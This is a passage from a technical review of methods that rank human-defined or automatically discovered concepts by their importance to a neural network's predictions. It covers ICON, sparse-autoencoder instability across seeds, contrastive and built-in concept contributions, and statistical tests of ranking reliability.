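Rane and colleagues first used simulated images of simple shapes, for which they could calculate the correct importances. Only 15 of 100 possible concepts influenced the images. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 30 concepts and 500 images. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong, ICON's errors in the two layers before the logit were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of the seven other methods. At the logit, the rule that counts only what a concept adds had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 compared with 0.15.

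Correlated concepts also affected ICON less than linear probes. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes gave the irrelevant ones 8 to 12 times as much importance as before, while ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much. In the layer before the logit, ICON's error stayed near 0.20 as the list grew from 5 to 100 concepts, and about 250 images were enough.

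However, the simulation suits ICON's rule. The 15 influential concepts were independent of one another, so in any pair with a built-in correlation, at most one concept mattered. The experiment therefore didn't test the case in the right-hand column, where two correlated concepts both matter.

They next tested ten skin-cancer networks trained with the microscope artefact in 0 to 90 percent of the melanoma images. The artefact's share of the importance at the logits, excluding the unexplained part, rose from about 0 to 43 percent. In the earlier tests with artefacts absent from a network's training data, ICON gave them less than 1 percent of the importance in the last two layers, usually far less than probes and CAVs did. But the same rule could hide a second shortcut that a network does use, if that shortcut almost always occurs with a stronger one.

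For the network that estimates age from brain scans, ICON attributed about 77 percent of the variance in the prediction to age and left about 22 percent unexplained. The next three concepts were the date of the scan (0.4 percent), reaction time (0.1 percent) and frequency of drinking (0.1 percent). The statistical test that had detected no dependence on employment status or sex found significant effects for exactly these three. Blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

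The unexplained share is a useful sign that the list of concepts may be incomplete, but it doesn't identify what is missing, and it also includes concepts that the network stores nonlinearly. ICON doesn't calculate a standard error for each concept, so an analyst who wants to rank 0.4 percent above 0.1 percent should repeat the analysis on resampled data.

In layers before the logit, ICON measures how much the layer encodes each concept. In the simulation, the correct importance of 13 concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the outcome was still above zero in the inner layers. Only the shares at the logit describe the output, and they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers it. Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through several layers and then testing the leading candidates separately.

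### What a joint ranking can get wrong

A regression weight describes how the logit varies across photos, while a conceptual sensitivity describes how it would change if someone altered one photo's activations. The two can differ even in a linear network. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.9. The logit equals the first activation, and the only listed concept corresponds to the second. The sensitivity to that concept is 0, but its regression weight is 0.9. Adding a concept that corresponds to the first activation reduces that weight to 0.

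A linear regression can also miss a strong effect. If the logit is the square of a concept's amount and the amounts are spread evenly around zero, the concept's weight is zero even though the logit depends only on that concept. But regression can detect the effect of stripes where TCAV fails because the logit is saturated, as long as the probe dataset also contains photos with few stripes.

A fitted sum is a simplified model of the network, and a good overall fit doesn't make each term meaningful. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranked concepts for individual images by multiplying each concept's weight by its estimated amount. Even among correctly classified images, only about 55 percent contained their top-ranked concept.

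Shrinkage introduces its own error, because a concept can be important to the network but hard to measure. Suppose ordinary least squares correctly gives a faint medical sign a weight of 1 and a conspicuous ruler a weight of 0.6. Both have *A* = 100, but the penalty *ē*²/λ is 300 for the sign and 10 for the ruler.

| | Faint sign | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| U-ACE's weight | 0.25 | 0.55 |
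| Posterior standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 5.0 | 5.7 |

U-ACE ranks the ruler first. It also gives the faint sign a smaller uncertainty, because the posterior variance, 1/(*A* + *ē*²/λ), falls as the measurement error grows. The posterior therefore describes how far the weight could be from zero under the prior's assumption that concepts with large errors have little influence.

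A low rank from U-ACE can mean that a concept is unimportant, rare in the probe dataset or difficult for CLIP to recognise. Before concluding that the concept is unimportant, an analyst should check how often it appears in the dataset and how well CLIP recognises it in labelled photos. Refitting with a weaker penalty would then show whether the low rank comes from the data or from the prior.

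## Ranking concepts that are discovered automatically

The methods described so far rank concepts that a person listed, but a program can also find concepts by searching the activations for recurring patterns. It first learns a concept dictionary, a set of directions whose weighted sums approximate the activations, and then ranks the directions by their effect on the logit. This saves the work of collecting example images for each concept, but a second run may produce different concepts as well as a different order.

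### Learning a dictionary from activations

Suppose a layer's activations are (2, 1, 3) for a zebra photo, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Twice the first direction plus the second gives (2, 1, 3). The coefficients, 2 and 1, measure how much of each concept the photo contains. The directions are unnamed, so the analyst interprets each one by looking at the images with the largest coefficients for it and deciding what they have in common.

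*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* treats the older ways of learning a dictionary as versions of one problem, and sparse autoencoders fit the same scheme. Let *A* contain the activations, with one row per image, *U* the coefficients and *V* the directions. Each method looks for the *U* and *V* that minimise the total squared error of the approximation,

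‖*A* − *UV*ᵀ‖²

but under different constraints:

| Method | Constraint | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | each row of *U* has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | each image contains exactly one concept, the average of its cluster |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | *U* ≥ 0 and *V* ≥ 0 | concepts can add up but can't cancel |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | *U* = σ(*AW* + *b*), with few non-zero entries | a small network computes the coefficients, and only a few concepts are active at once |

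In the last row, *W* and *b* are learned weights, and σ sets most of the coefficients to zero. The TopK version of σ, for example, keeps only the *K* largest.

*A Holistic Approach* recommends NMF as a compromise between reconstruction error and stability. On the last layer of ResNet50 before the logits, the relative reconstruction error was 0.57 for NMF, 0.66 for k-means and 0.54 for principal component analysis, which requires the directions to be at right angles. To measure stability, the researchers relearned the dictionaries from different subsets of 1,000 images and matched up the directions. The average difference, on a scale where 0 means identical directions, was 0.14 for NMF, 0.08 for k-means and 0.38 for principal component analysis.

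Analysts usually fit k-means or NMF to the images of one class. SAEs can learn from hundreds of millions of activations, so one dictionary can cover all classes and contain thousands of concepts. SAEs are also a standard tool for language models, where every token (a word or part of a word) has its own activations. The dictionary then describes tokens in context, and the output of interest is often the logit of a possible next token.

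### Five ways to score a concept

A concept that helps to reconstruct the activations doesn't necessarily affect the prediction, so each concept also needs an importance score.

The later layers turn a photo's coefficients, *u*, into a logit, *g*(*u*). An analyst can change one coefficient and see how the logit responds, so any method that measures the importance of pixels can also measure the importance of concepts. The slope of *g* with respect to one coefficient is the directional derivative that TCAV uses. The scores below measure more than this slope. The first four use a baseline in which all the coefficients are zero.

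| Score | Formula for concept *i* |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | *u*ᵢ ∂*g*(*u*)/∂*u*ᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | *u*ᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂*g*(*tu*)/∂*u*ᵢ d*t* |
| Removal | *g*(*u*) − *g*(*u* with *u*ᵢ = 0) |
| Shapley value | average of *g*(earlier concepts and *i*) − *g*(earlier concepts) over all orders of adding the concepts |
| Sobol index | E[Var(*g*(*mu*) given every multiplier except *m*ᵢ)] / Var(*g*(*mu*)) |

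To compute the Sobol index, the analyst multiplies each concept's coefficient by a separate random number between 0 and 1. A concept's index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when the other concepts' multipliers are held fixed.

At the last layer before the logits, the rest of the network is linear. The logit is then *w*·*a* + *b*, where *a* is the activations, and replacing *a* with its approximation gives

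*g*(*u*) = *b* + Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, with *c*ᵢ = *w*·*v*ᵢ

The slope for concept *i* is *c*ᵢ everywhere, so gradient times activation and integrated gradients both give *u*ᵢ*c*ᵢ. Setting *u*ᵢ to zero lowers the logit by *u*ᵢ*c*ᵢ whichever other concepts are present, so removal and the Shapley value give the same result. All four scores are therefore the concept's weight times its activation. (The appendix of *A Holistic Approach* gives half this value for integrated gradients, which is a slip, but it wouldn't change the order.)

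The Sobol index is (*u*ᵢ*c*ᵢ)² divided by the sum of these squares over all concepts. It ranks concepts by the size of their contribution, regardless of sign, so a concept that lowers the logit by 3 ranks above one that raises it by 2.

*A Holistic Approach* proves that ranking concepts by weight times activation is optimal at this layer under three tests that remove or add concepts. The proof applies to the logit computed from the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. The part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct also affects the real logit, but this effect is not attributed to any concept.

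### When the scores disagree

In earlier layers the rest of the network isn't linear, and the choice of score can reverse the order. Suppose the output is

max(0, 3*a* − 2) + 1.5*b*

where *a* is now the amount of stripes and *b* the amount of mane. Both are 1 for a certain photo, so the output is 2.5. Stripes have no effect until their amount exceeds two thirds, after which the output rises steeply.

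| Score | Stripes | Mane |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 3 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1.5 |
| Removal | 1 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sobol index | 0.31 | 0.69 |

All the scores rank mane first except gradient times activation, which ranks stripes first. Its two values add up to 4.5, more than the whole output, because the method treats the steep slope at *a* = 1 as if it continued down to zero. It is still the right score for small changes. Ten percent more stripes would raise the output by 0.3, compared with 0.15 for ten percent more mane. Removal is the right score for measuring how much the output would drop without each concept.

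Removal can underrate concepts that can replace each other. Suppose the output is max(*a*, *b*) + 0.4*c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the amounts of stripes, mane and grass, and all three are 1. Removing only the stripes or only the mane doesn't change the output, because the other is still there. Removal therefore gives both a score of 0 and ranks grass first with 0.4. The Shapley values (0.5, 0.5 and 0.4) and the Sobol indices (0.48, 0.48 and 0.19) both rank grass last.

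Exact Shapley values, however, require evaluating every combination of concepts. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations and 50 have about a quadrillion, so for an SAE with thousands of concepts the analyst can only estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

These scores apply to single photos. To rank concepts for a class, *A Holistic Approach* counts the images in which each concept scores highest. It also records how often the network classifies those images correctly. For the class "lemon" in ResNet50, peel texture scored highest in 90 percent of the images. When "pile of round, yellow objects" scored highest, the network was right only 40 percent of the time. However, a concept that always comes second gets a count of zero, even if its effect is nearly as large as that of the top concept.

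### Another seed, another list of concepts

When concepts are learned rather than supplied by the analyst, repeating the analysis can change the concepts themselves as well as their order. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on image networks and found that the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no counterpart in another, where the closest direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

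Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this in language models. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then matched the concepts in each pair of SAEs twice, once by comparing the weights that read a concept from the activations and once by comparing the directions that write it back. Each matching made the average similarity as high as possible. A concept counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

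In Pythia 160M, a small language model, dictionaries of about 32,000 concepts trained with different random seeds shared only 42 percent of their concepts. In Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 concepts shared 30 percent. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 percent of the concepts still appeared in only one dictionary. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

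A concept with a convincing description may not reappear in another dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found a concept that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to the concept it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each concept reappears. On average, a concept reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of the concepts reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent in at most 5 percent. The average isn't directly comparable with the 42 percent for Pythia, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues counted a similarity of 0.7 as a match and didn't compare the reading weights.

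The stability of learned concepts also depends on how many can be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of concepts were stable with 64 active concepts, 56 percent with 128 and almost none with 256. An analyst who sets this number high to improve reconstruction may therefore get a list of concepts that no other run would produce.

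### What an unstable dictionary does to a ranking

These experiments mostly compare dictionaries, so they don't measure how often the top of a ranking changes. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable concepts and four times as many unstable ones, because unstable concepts are active less often. Removing the unstable concepts did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's prediction of the next token. So if an analyst ranks concepts by their average effect over many texts, most unstable concepts will probably be far down the list.

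The result is less reassuring for single predictions, because an unstable concept was active on only 0.18 percent of tokens on average. Even a concept with a large effect on those tokens would have a small average effect. Many unstable concepts responded to word fragments or punctuation, which could matter a great deal for a particular prediction.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable concepts from different runs lie in similar low-dimensional regions of activation space. Each run seems to find the same region but represent it with different directions. To see how this could affect a ranking, suppose the region is a plane, a token's activations in it are (1, 1), and the logit's weights are (3, 1).

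| | Directions | Coefficients | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Run 2 | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 and 0 | 4 and 0 |

Both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly, and the contributions add up to 4 in both. But a concept outside the plane that contributes 3.5 would rank first in run 1 and second in run 2. Every direction in one run also has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a direction in the other, so all the concepts would count as having reappeared under the usual threshold of 0.7. An analyst who suspects this problem can add up the contributions of closely related concepts and rank the groups instead.

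The size of the dictionary can also change the ranking. A larger dictionary may replace one general concept with several specific ones. If a concept that contributed 4 splits into two that contribute 2 each, both rank below a concept that contributes 3, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Attempts to make dictionaries repeatable

The simplest remedy is to choose a more stable type of SAE, usually at some cost in accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2:

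| Type of SAE | Active concepts per token | Variance explained | Almost never reappear | Almost always reappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on large coefficients | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

ReLU sets negative coefficients to zero, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each concept, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of *K*. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK less stable than ReLU, but at least one other study found the reverse, possibly because the SAEs differed in how many of their concepts were never active. Longer training helped, but about 8 percent of the TopK concepts still almost never reappeared after ten billion tokens.

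Fel and colleagues proposed a constraint on the directions. In an archetypal SAE, every direction must be a weighted average of real activations, or in practice of 32,000 cluster centres computed from them:

*D* = *WC*, with *W* ≥ 0 and each row of *W* adding up to 1

Here *C* contains the cluster centres and *D* the directions. A relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages. In DINOv2, an image network, matched directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Both explained about 89 percent of the variance. A version of NMF was also stable, at 0.93, but explained only 67 percent.

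*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) disputes the explanation for this result. The archetypal SAEs all started from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the experiment on Pythia 160M with random starting points. After 50 million tokens, the average distance between the dictionaries was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, where 0 means identical.

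They also criticise the similarity measure. If all activations share a large average component, any two cluster centres point in roughly the same direction. Subtracting this component reduced the average similarity between different cluster centres from 0.36 in Pythia and 0.30 in DINOv2 to close to zero in both.

The random-start experiment is strong evidence that the constraint alone doesn't make dictionaries converge in that language model. A fixed starting point still helps others reproduce a ranking. But agreement between runs that start from the same dictionary is weak evidence that the model uses those concepts, just as repeating TCAV with the same biased photos does little to show that the CAV is right.

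Fel and colleagues also found that archetypal SAEs did better in a test that doesn't compare runs. They made images by combining four objects and checked whether the dictionary had a concept for each kind of object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE recognised the objects with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for TopK.

Other remedies change how the SAE's encoder reads concepts from the activations. *Aligned Training* (2026), by the researchers who criticised archetypal SAEs, requires the dot product of each concept's encoder weights and decoder direction to be 1. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries trained from different seeds were closer to each other throughout training with this method than with ordinary TopK.

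A concept's contribution depends on both its direction and its coefficient, so both need to be stable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) requires independent training runs to give approximately the same directions and coefficients, apart from their order and sign. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the single step that computes the coefficients with a separate optimisation for each input. Across four vision and language settings, this made the directions 17.6 percent more consistent and the coefficients 35.9 percent more consistent than the average of six types of SAE, so the improvement over the best of the six must be smaller.

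Another approach is to train several SAEs and keep the concepts they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the concepts from SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Some concepts became less stable during that training, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction and not merely noise.

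Analysts who can do only one run may still be able to flag concepts that might be unstable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* used six statistics from a single dictionary to predict which concepts would be stable. Given one stable and one unstable concept, the prediction ranked the stable one higher about 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent when it used only how often each concept was active.

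### Ranking concepts for one class against another

An analyst may want to know why a network called a dog a beagle instead of an English foxhound. The ordinary ranking for "beagle" is a poor guide, because floppy ears may raise both logits equally. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, published in July, rank concepts by their effect on the difference between the two logits:

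*M*(*u*) = *g*_beagle(*u*) − *g*_foxhound(*u*)

They apply integrated gradients to *M* with a baseline of zero. They work at the last layer, where the score is the concept's contribution to the beagle logit minus its contribution to the foxhound logit. Suppose floppy ears contribute 5 to "beagle" and 4.5 to "foxhound", while a short muzzle contributes 2 to "beagle" and 0 to "foxhound". Floppy ears rank first for "beagle", but their contrastive score is 0.5 and the muzzle's is 2, so the muzzle matters more for telling the breeds apart.

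Visser and colleagues used NMF to learn ten concepts per class from a ResNet50. When they compared beagles with foxhounds, one of the beagle concepts had a strongly negative contrastive score, meaning it favoured the foxhound. Another was important for beagles in general but much less important for this comparison. Many concepts raised the logits of both breeds, which may explain why the network often confuses them. More concepts clearly favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

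They tested the ranking on 202 pairs of classes by removing the top two concepts from the original activations. This changed the difference between the logits more than removing random concepts did, and more than removing the top concepts from the ordinary ranking, especially for concepts that favoured the other class. They used the original activations because NMF loses information, and for the same reason they advise caution about the exact size of the scores.

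This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of contrasting two classes, because the contrastive scores are signed, while the ordinary ranking used Sobol indices, which ignore the sign of an effect. Ranking by weight times activation for the beagle logit alone would have been a fairer comparison. The method also can rank only the concepts in its dictionary. If the feature that distinguishes foxhounds never appears in photos of beagles, a dictionary learned from those photos probably won't contain it.

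### Building the contributions into the network

All these scores approximate how a network uses concepts that it wasn't built to use. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, October 2025) instead builds the dictionary into the network. It inserts an SAE after one layer and passes only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, so information can reach the logits only through the concepts. All classes share the same concepts.

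The other layers are of a type called B-cos, which has no constant terms. For any given input, such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, although the matrix itself depends on the input. Multiplying the matrices of all the later layers gives one weight for each concept at each position in the image, so

logit = Σₖ (sum over positions of concept *k*'s weight × its activation)

The contributions add up exactly to the logit. In one example, the colour yellow, a concept from an early layer, supplied 4.3 percent of the logit for "school bus". The same calculation traces each concept back to the pixels that activated it.

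The modified networks lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, compared with the B-cos networks they were based on. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of contribution, the logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ordered concepts by gradients or Sobol indices, particularly in earlier layers. In one network, accuracy dropped sharply after they removed only a few concepts, because these concepts contributed to every decision. Ranking by contribution still did better when the researchers kept these concepts in the network.

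They also used the contributions to examine a basketball photo that the network had labelled as volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, while others contributed to only one. In a study with 38 volunteers, participants found the concepts much easier to interpret than the network's original channels. The study didn't test whether people understood the ranking.

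Concepts' contributions can add up exactly to the output even when a concept's contribution differs from the effect of removing it. For example, a unit that computes max(0, *a* − *b*) outputs 1 when *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The contributions are 2 and −1, which add up to 1. But removing *a* lowers the output by only 1, because the output can't fall below zero.

FaCT also can't explain a network already in use, because it replaces that network with a modified one. Its concepts still depend on the seed. Retraining the SAE with a different seed could give a network with similar accuracy but different concepts, and the contributions would add up exactly in both networks.

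## How to check whether a ranking can be trusted

A trustworthy ranking of concepts should come out in the same order when the analysis is repeated, and that order should match what the model computes. Good statistical tools exist for checking repeatability, but their developers tested them on other kinds of importance scores. Checking the order against the model is harder because nobody knows the correct ranking for an ordinary network.

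### How well two rankings agree

Spearman's correlation compares each concept's place in two rankings. With *n* concepts and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a concept's two places. Kendall's correlation compares pairs of concepts:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Both equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Top-*k* overlap is the share of one ranking's top *k* concepts that also appear in the other's top *k*, in any order.

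Suppose one run ranks five concepts as striped, zigzagged, dotted, grass, sky. The table compares this with three possible results of a second run.

| Second run | Spearman | Kendall | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zigzagged, striped, dotted, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| striped, dotted, zigzagged, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| striped, zigzagged, dotted, sky, grass | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

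The correlations are the same in all three cases, but only the first changes the most important concept. In longer lists, such a change lowers the correlations even less. With 30 concepts, swapping the top two leaves Spearman's correlation at 0.9996 and Kendall's at 0.995. If first place matters, the analyst should report how often each concept came first.

Ties can also make a ranking look more stable than it is. If five concepts have the same score and the software sorts ties alphabetically, they appear in the same order every time.

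### What to repeat

Agreement between runs shows that a ranking is robust only to the things that changed between them. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) show this in *Confident Feature Ranking* for input features, such as the month in a model that predicts bicycle rentals. They put the importance scores in a table with one column per feature and one row per repetition. The kind of uncertainty the analysis measures depends on what each row represents.

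In the bicycle example, each row was one observation and the model stayed fixed. Across 1,000 samples of 50 observations, one order appeared 69.4 percent of the time and another, with "month" and "working day" placed differently, 29.1 percent. In another experiment, each row was a newly trained model, so the result describes the training procedure rather than any particular model. The models were about equally accurate, but with ten of them the ranking was still uncertain.

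With TCAV, each repetition should be a complete run, with new concept images, new reference images and a new CAV for every concept. Individual zebra photos don't count as repetitions because they all share one CAV, and Schnoor and colleagues warn that variation across a class's inputs doesn't measure the CAV's uncertainty. Each run should also use new zebra photos if the claim is about zebras in general, and should keep the same network if the claim is about that network.

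Few analysts have enough concept images for many separate sets, but they can use the bootstrap, in which each run draws 50 images at random from the same 50, allowing repeats. The standard deviation of the difference between two concepts' scores across runs estimates the standard error of that difference. Dividing this standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs, as a t-test does, would be wrong because all the runs reuse the same 50 images.

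### Testing the difference between two concepts

These invented scores come from five runs, each with its own images:

| Run | Striped | Zigzagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.010 |

Striped is ahead in every run by about the same amount, even though the two sets of scores overlap a lot. A paired test uses the differences within each run, whose average has a standard error of 0.010/√5, or 0.0045, so *t* is 11. If we treated the two sets as unrelated, the difference in averages would have a standard error of 0.039 and *t* would be only 1.3. Pairing helps here because the two scores rise and fall together, which can happen when both concepts use the same reference images.

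A full ranking involves many such tests. Five concepts make ten pairs, and testing each pair in both directions makes 20 tests. Neuhof and Benjamini adjust for this with Holm's procedure, among others. To keep the chance of any false result below 5 percent, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. They then calculate a confidence interval for each feature's place:

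best place = 1 + number of features that are significantly more important

worst place = number of features − number that are significantly less important

Suppose the only significant differences are that striped is more important than dotted, grass and sky; zigzagged is more important than grass and sky; and dotted is more important than sky.

| Concept | Significantly more important concepts | Significantly less important concepts | Possible places |
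|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0 | 3 | 1–2 |
| Zigzagged | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Dotted | 1 | 1 | 2–4 |
| Grass | 2 | 0 | 3–5 |
| Sky | 3 | 0 | 4–5 |

Either "striped" or "zigzagged" could rank first. If the individual tests are valid, there is at least a 95 percent chance that all five intervals contain the correct ranks. When two features are equally important, each feature's interval should include both ranks. In a dataset with 118 features, 31 had exactly zero importance, and each of their intervals covered the last 31 ranks.

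In simulations, Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals contained all the correct places almost 100 percent of the time, although the target was 90 percent, so they are wider than necessary. They can still fail if a few scores are extremely large. A simpler method, which ranks the features in many bootstrap samples and takes the range of places each one usually occupies, fell short of the target in some conditions, perhaps partly because noise can only move the top feature down.

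### Checking only the top places

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed a more powerful test for analysts who care only about the top of the list. It compares the highest score with all the others. If that result is significant, it compares the second-highest score with all those below it, and it continues until a test fails. The places confirmed before that point are all correct with a probability of at least 95 percent. When the runner-up is the strongest challenger, first place is significant if

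(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) > 1.96

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two highest scores and *e*₁ and *e*₂ their standard errors. A one-sided test would normally use 1.64, but the analyst chose the winner after seeing the scores. The method needs no further correction for the number of features.

Suppose the top three scores are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.69, each with a standard error of 0.03. The gap between first and second is 2.4 standard errors of the difference, while the gap between second and third is only 0.2. The test therefore confirms which concept ranks first, but not the order of the next two.

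The same formula gives the number of runs an analyst needs. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, confirming a difference of 0.05 takes about 31 runs, and a difference of 0.01 takes about 770. Adding runs until the ordinary test succeeds isn't valid, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Goldwasser and Hooker also offer a sequential version that allows this, but it requires stronger evidence. It usually couldn't confirm the order of the top five within the available computing budget.

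They tested their methods on SHAP and LIME, which measure the importance of input features for single predictions. For each of five datasets, they explained each of 30 predictions 50 times. When they applied the ordinary tests to finished rankings, the error rates never exceeded the chosen level. But on a credit dataset, the 5 percent test couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions.

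Neither paper tested its method on concepts. The formulas could apply to concept scores, but Goldwasser and Hooker assume independent, normally distributed scores with known variances. TCAV scores that share reference photos aren't independent, and scores that jump between 0 and 1 are far from normal. Neuhof and Benjamini's method uses paired tests, which allow for shared photos, so it is probably the safer choice for concepts if there are enough runs for the average differences to be roughly normal.

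### Ranking landscapes by pairwise wins

In the April 2026 landscape study by de la Brosse and colleagues, the leading concepts tied for stoneflies as well as caddisflies. Hedgerows, isolated trees, woodland, wetland and permanent grassland all scored 0.90 in the adapted ResNet50 for the presence of stoneflies.

The researchers also compared the 15 concepts in pairs. To compare woodland with wetland, for example, they computed a relative CAV by the difference of means. Woodland won if moving along this direction raised the "presence" logit for more than half of the places where the insect was found. They then ranked the concepts by their number of wins.

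Woodland ranked first for stoneflies and wetland for caddisflies, but both rankings have the same six concepts at the top, and their Spearman correlation is 0.81. The difference in first place isn't necessarily an error, because each insect has its own network.

The study's 500 repetitions don't show how stable this ranking is. Each one used new random image patches for the single-concept scores, but the pairwise comparisons don't use random patches. The paper doesn't describe repeating the comparisons with other concept images. Repeating them with the same images and network would always give the same order. Some concepts had only 20 images, so using different images could well change their ranks. Bootstrapping the concept images would test this with little extra computation, since the software has already computed the activations and gradients.

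Counting wins also discards the margin, so a concept that wins in 51 percent of places gets the same credit as one that wins in all of them. The results can also be circular. Suppose the order of importance is woodland, wetland, hedgerows in a third of the places; wetland, hedgerows, woodland in another third; and hedgerows, woodland, wetland in the rest. Woodland then beats wetland, wetland beats hedgerows, and hedgerows beat woodland, each in two thirds of the places, so all three tie.

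The ranking also comes from only one type of network. Woodland's score for stoneflies was 0.85 in a small convolutional network but 0.13 in a small vision transformer. The transformer was less accurate. It scored a place with stoneflies higher than a place without them 72 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the adapted ResNet50. The networks may really use different concepts, so woodland's first place shouldn't be treated as a finding about stoneflies. De la Brosse and colleagues make the same point about concept explanations in general.

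### Deleting and inserting concepts

One way to test a ranking against the model is to remove concepts from the activations, starting with the most important, and plot the logit after each removal. If the ranking is good, this deletion curve should fall quickly. An insertion curve plots the logit as concepts are added in the same order, starting with none of them, and should rise quickly if the ranking is good.

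Suppose four concepts contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 to a logit of 10.

| Order of deletion | Logit after each deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | 7, 2, 1, 0 | 2.5 |
| Random (expected values) | 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 3.75 |
| Reversed | 9, 8, 5, 0 | 5.5 |

The ranking with the wrong concept first still does much better than a random order, so beating random orders is weak evidence that a ranking has the right concept first. A better check is to remove each of the top two concepts separately and compare the effects on the model's output.

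Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that deletion tests are unreliable. It isn't clear how to delete a concept completely without affecting others. For example, painting over a zebra's stripes with grey may also hide its outline. Deletion can also produce activations that the network never encounters with real images. Many layers never output negative numbers, so subtracting 0.5 from an activation of 0.2 gives −0.3, which those layers can't produce. We may learn nothing about how later layers handle real photos from how they respond to such a value.

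This objection is strongest for deletions in the image or in early layers. If the rest of the network is linear, removing a given amount of a concept changes the logit by the same amount whether or not the activations are realistic. In earlier layers, the analyst can at least measure how far the altered activations are from the nearest real ones. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* uses a similar measure for activations rebuilt from a concept dictionary. If the altered activations are much further away than those of new, unaltered photos, the deletion curve is weak evidence.

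### Known answers and controls

Researchers can also train a network on data that makes it depend on chosen concepts, as in the caption experiment and in ICON's tests with pasted artefacts. Testing a ranking this way requires several concepts of different importance, preferably including two of similar importance and one that the network doesn't use but that is correlated with an important concept.

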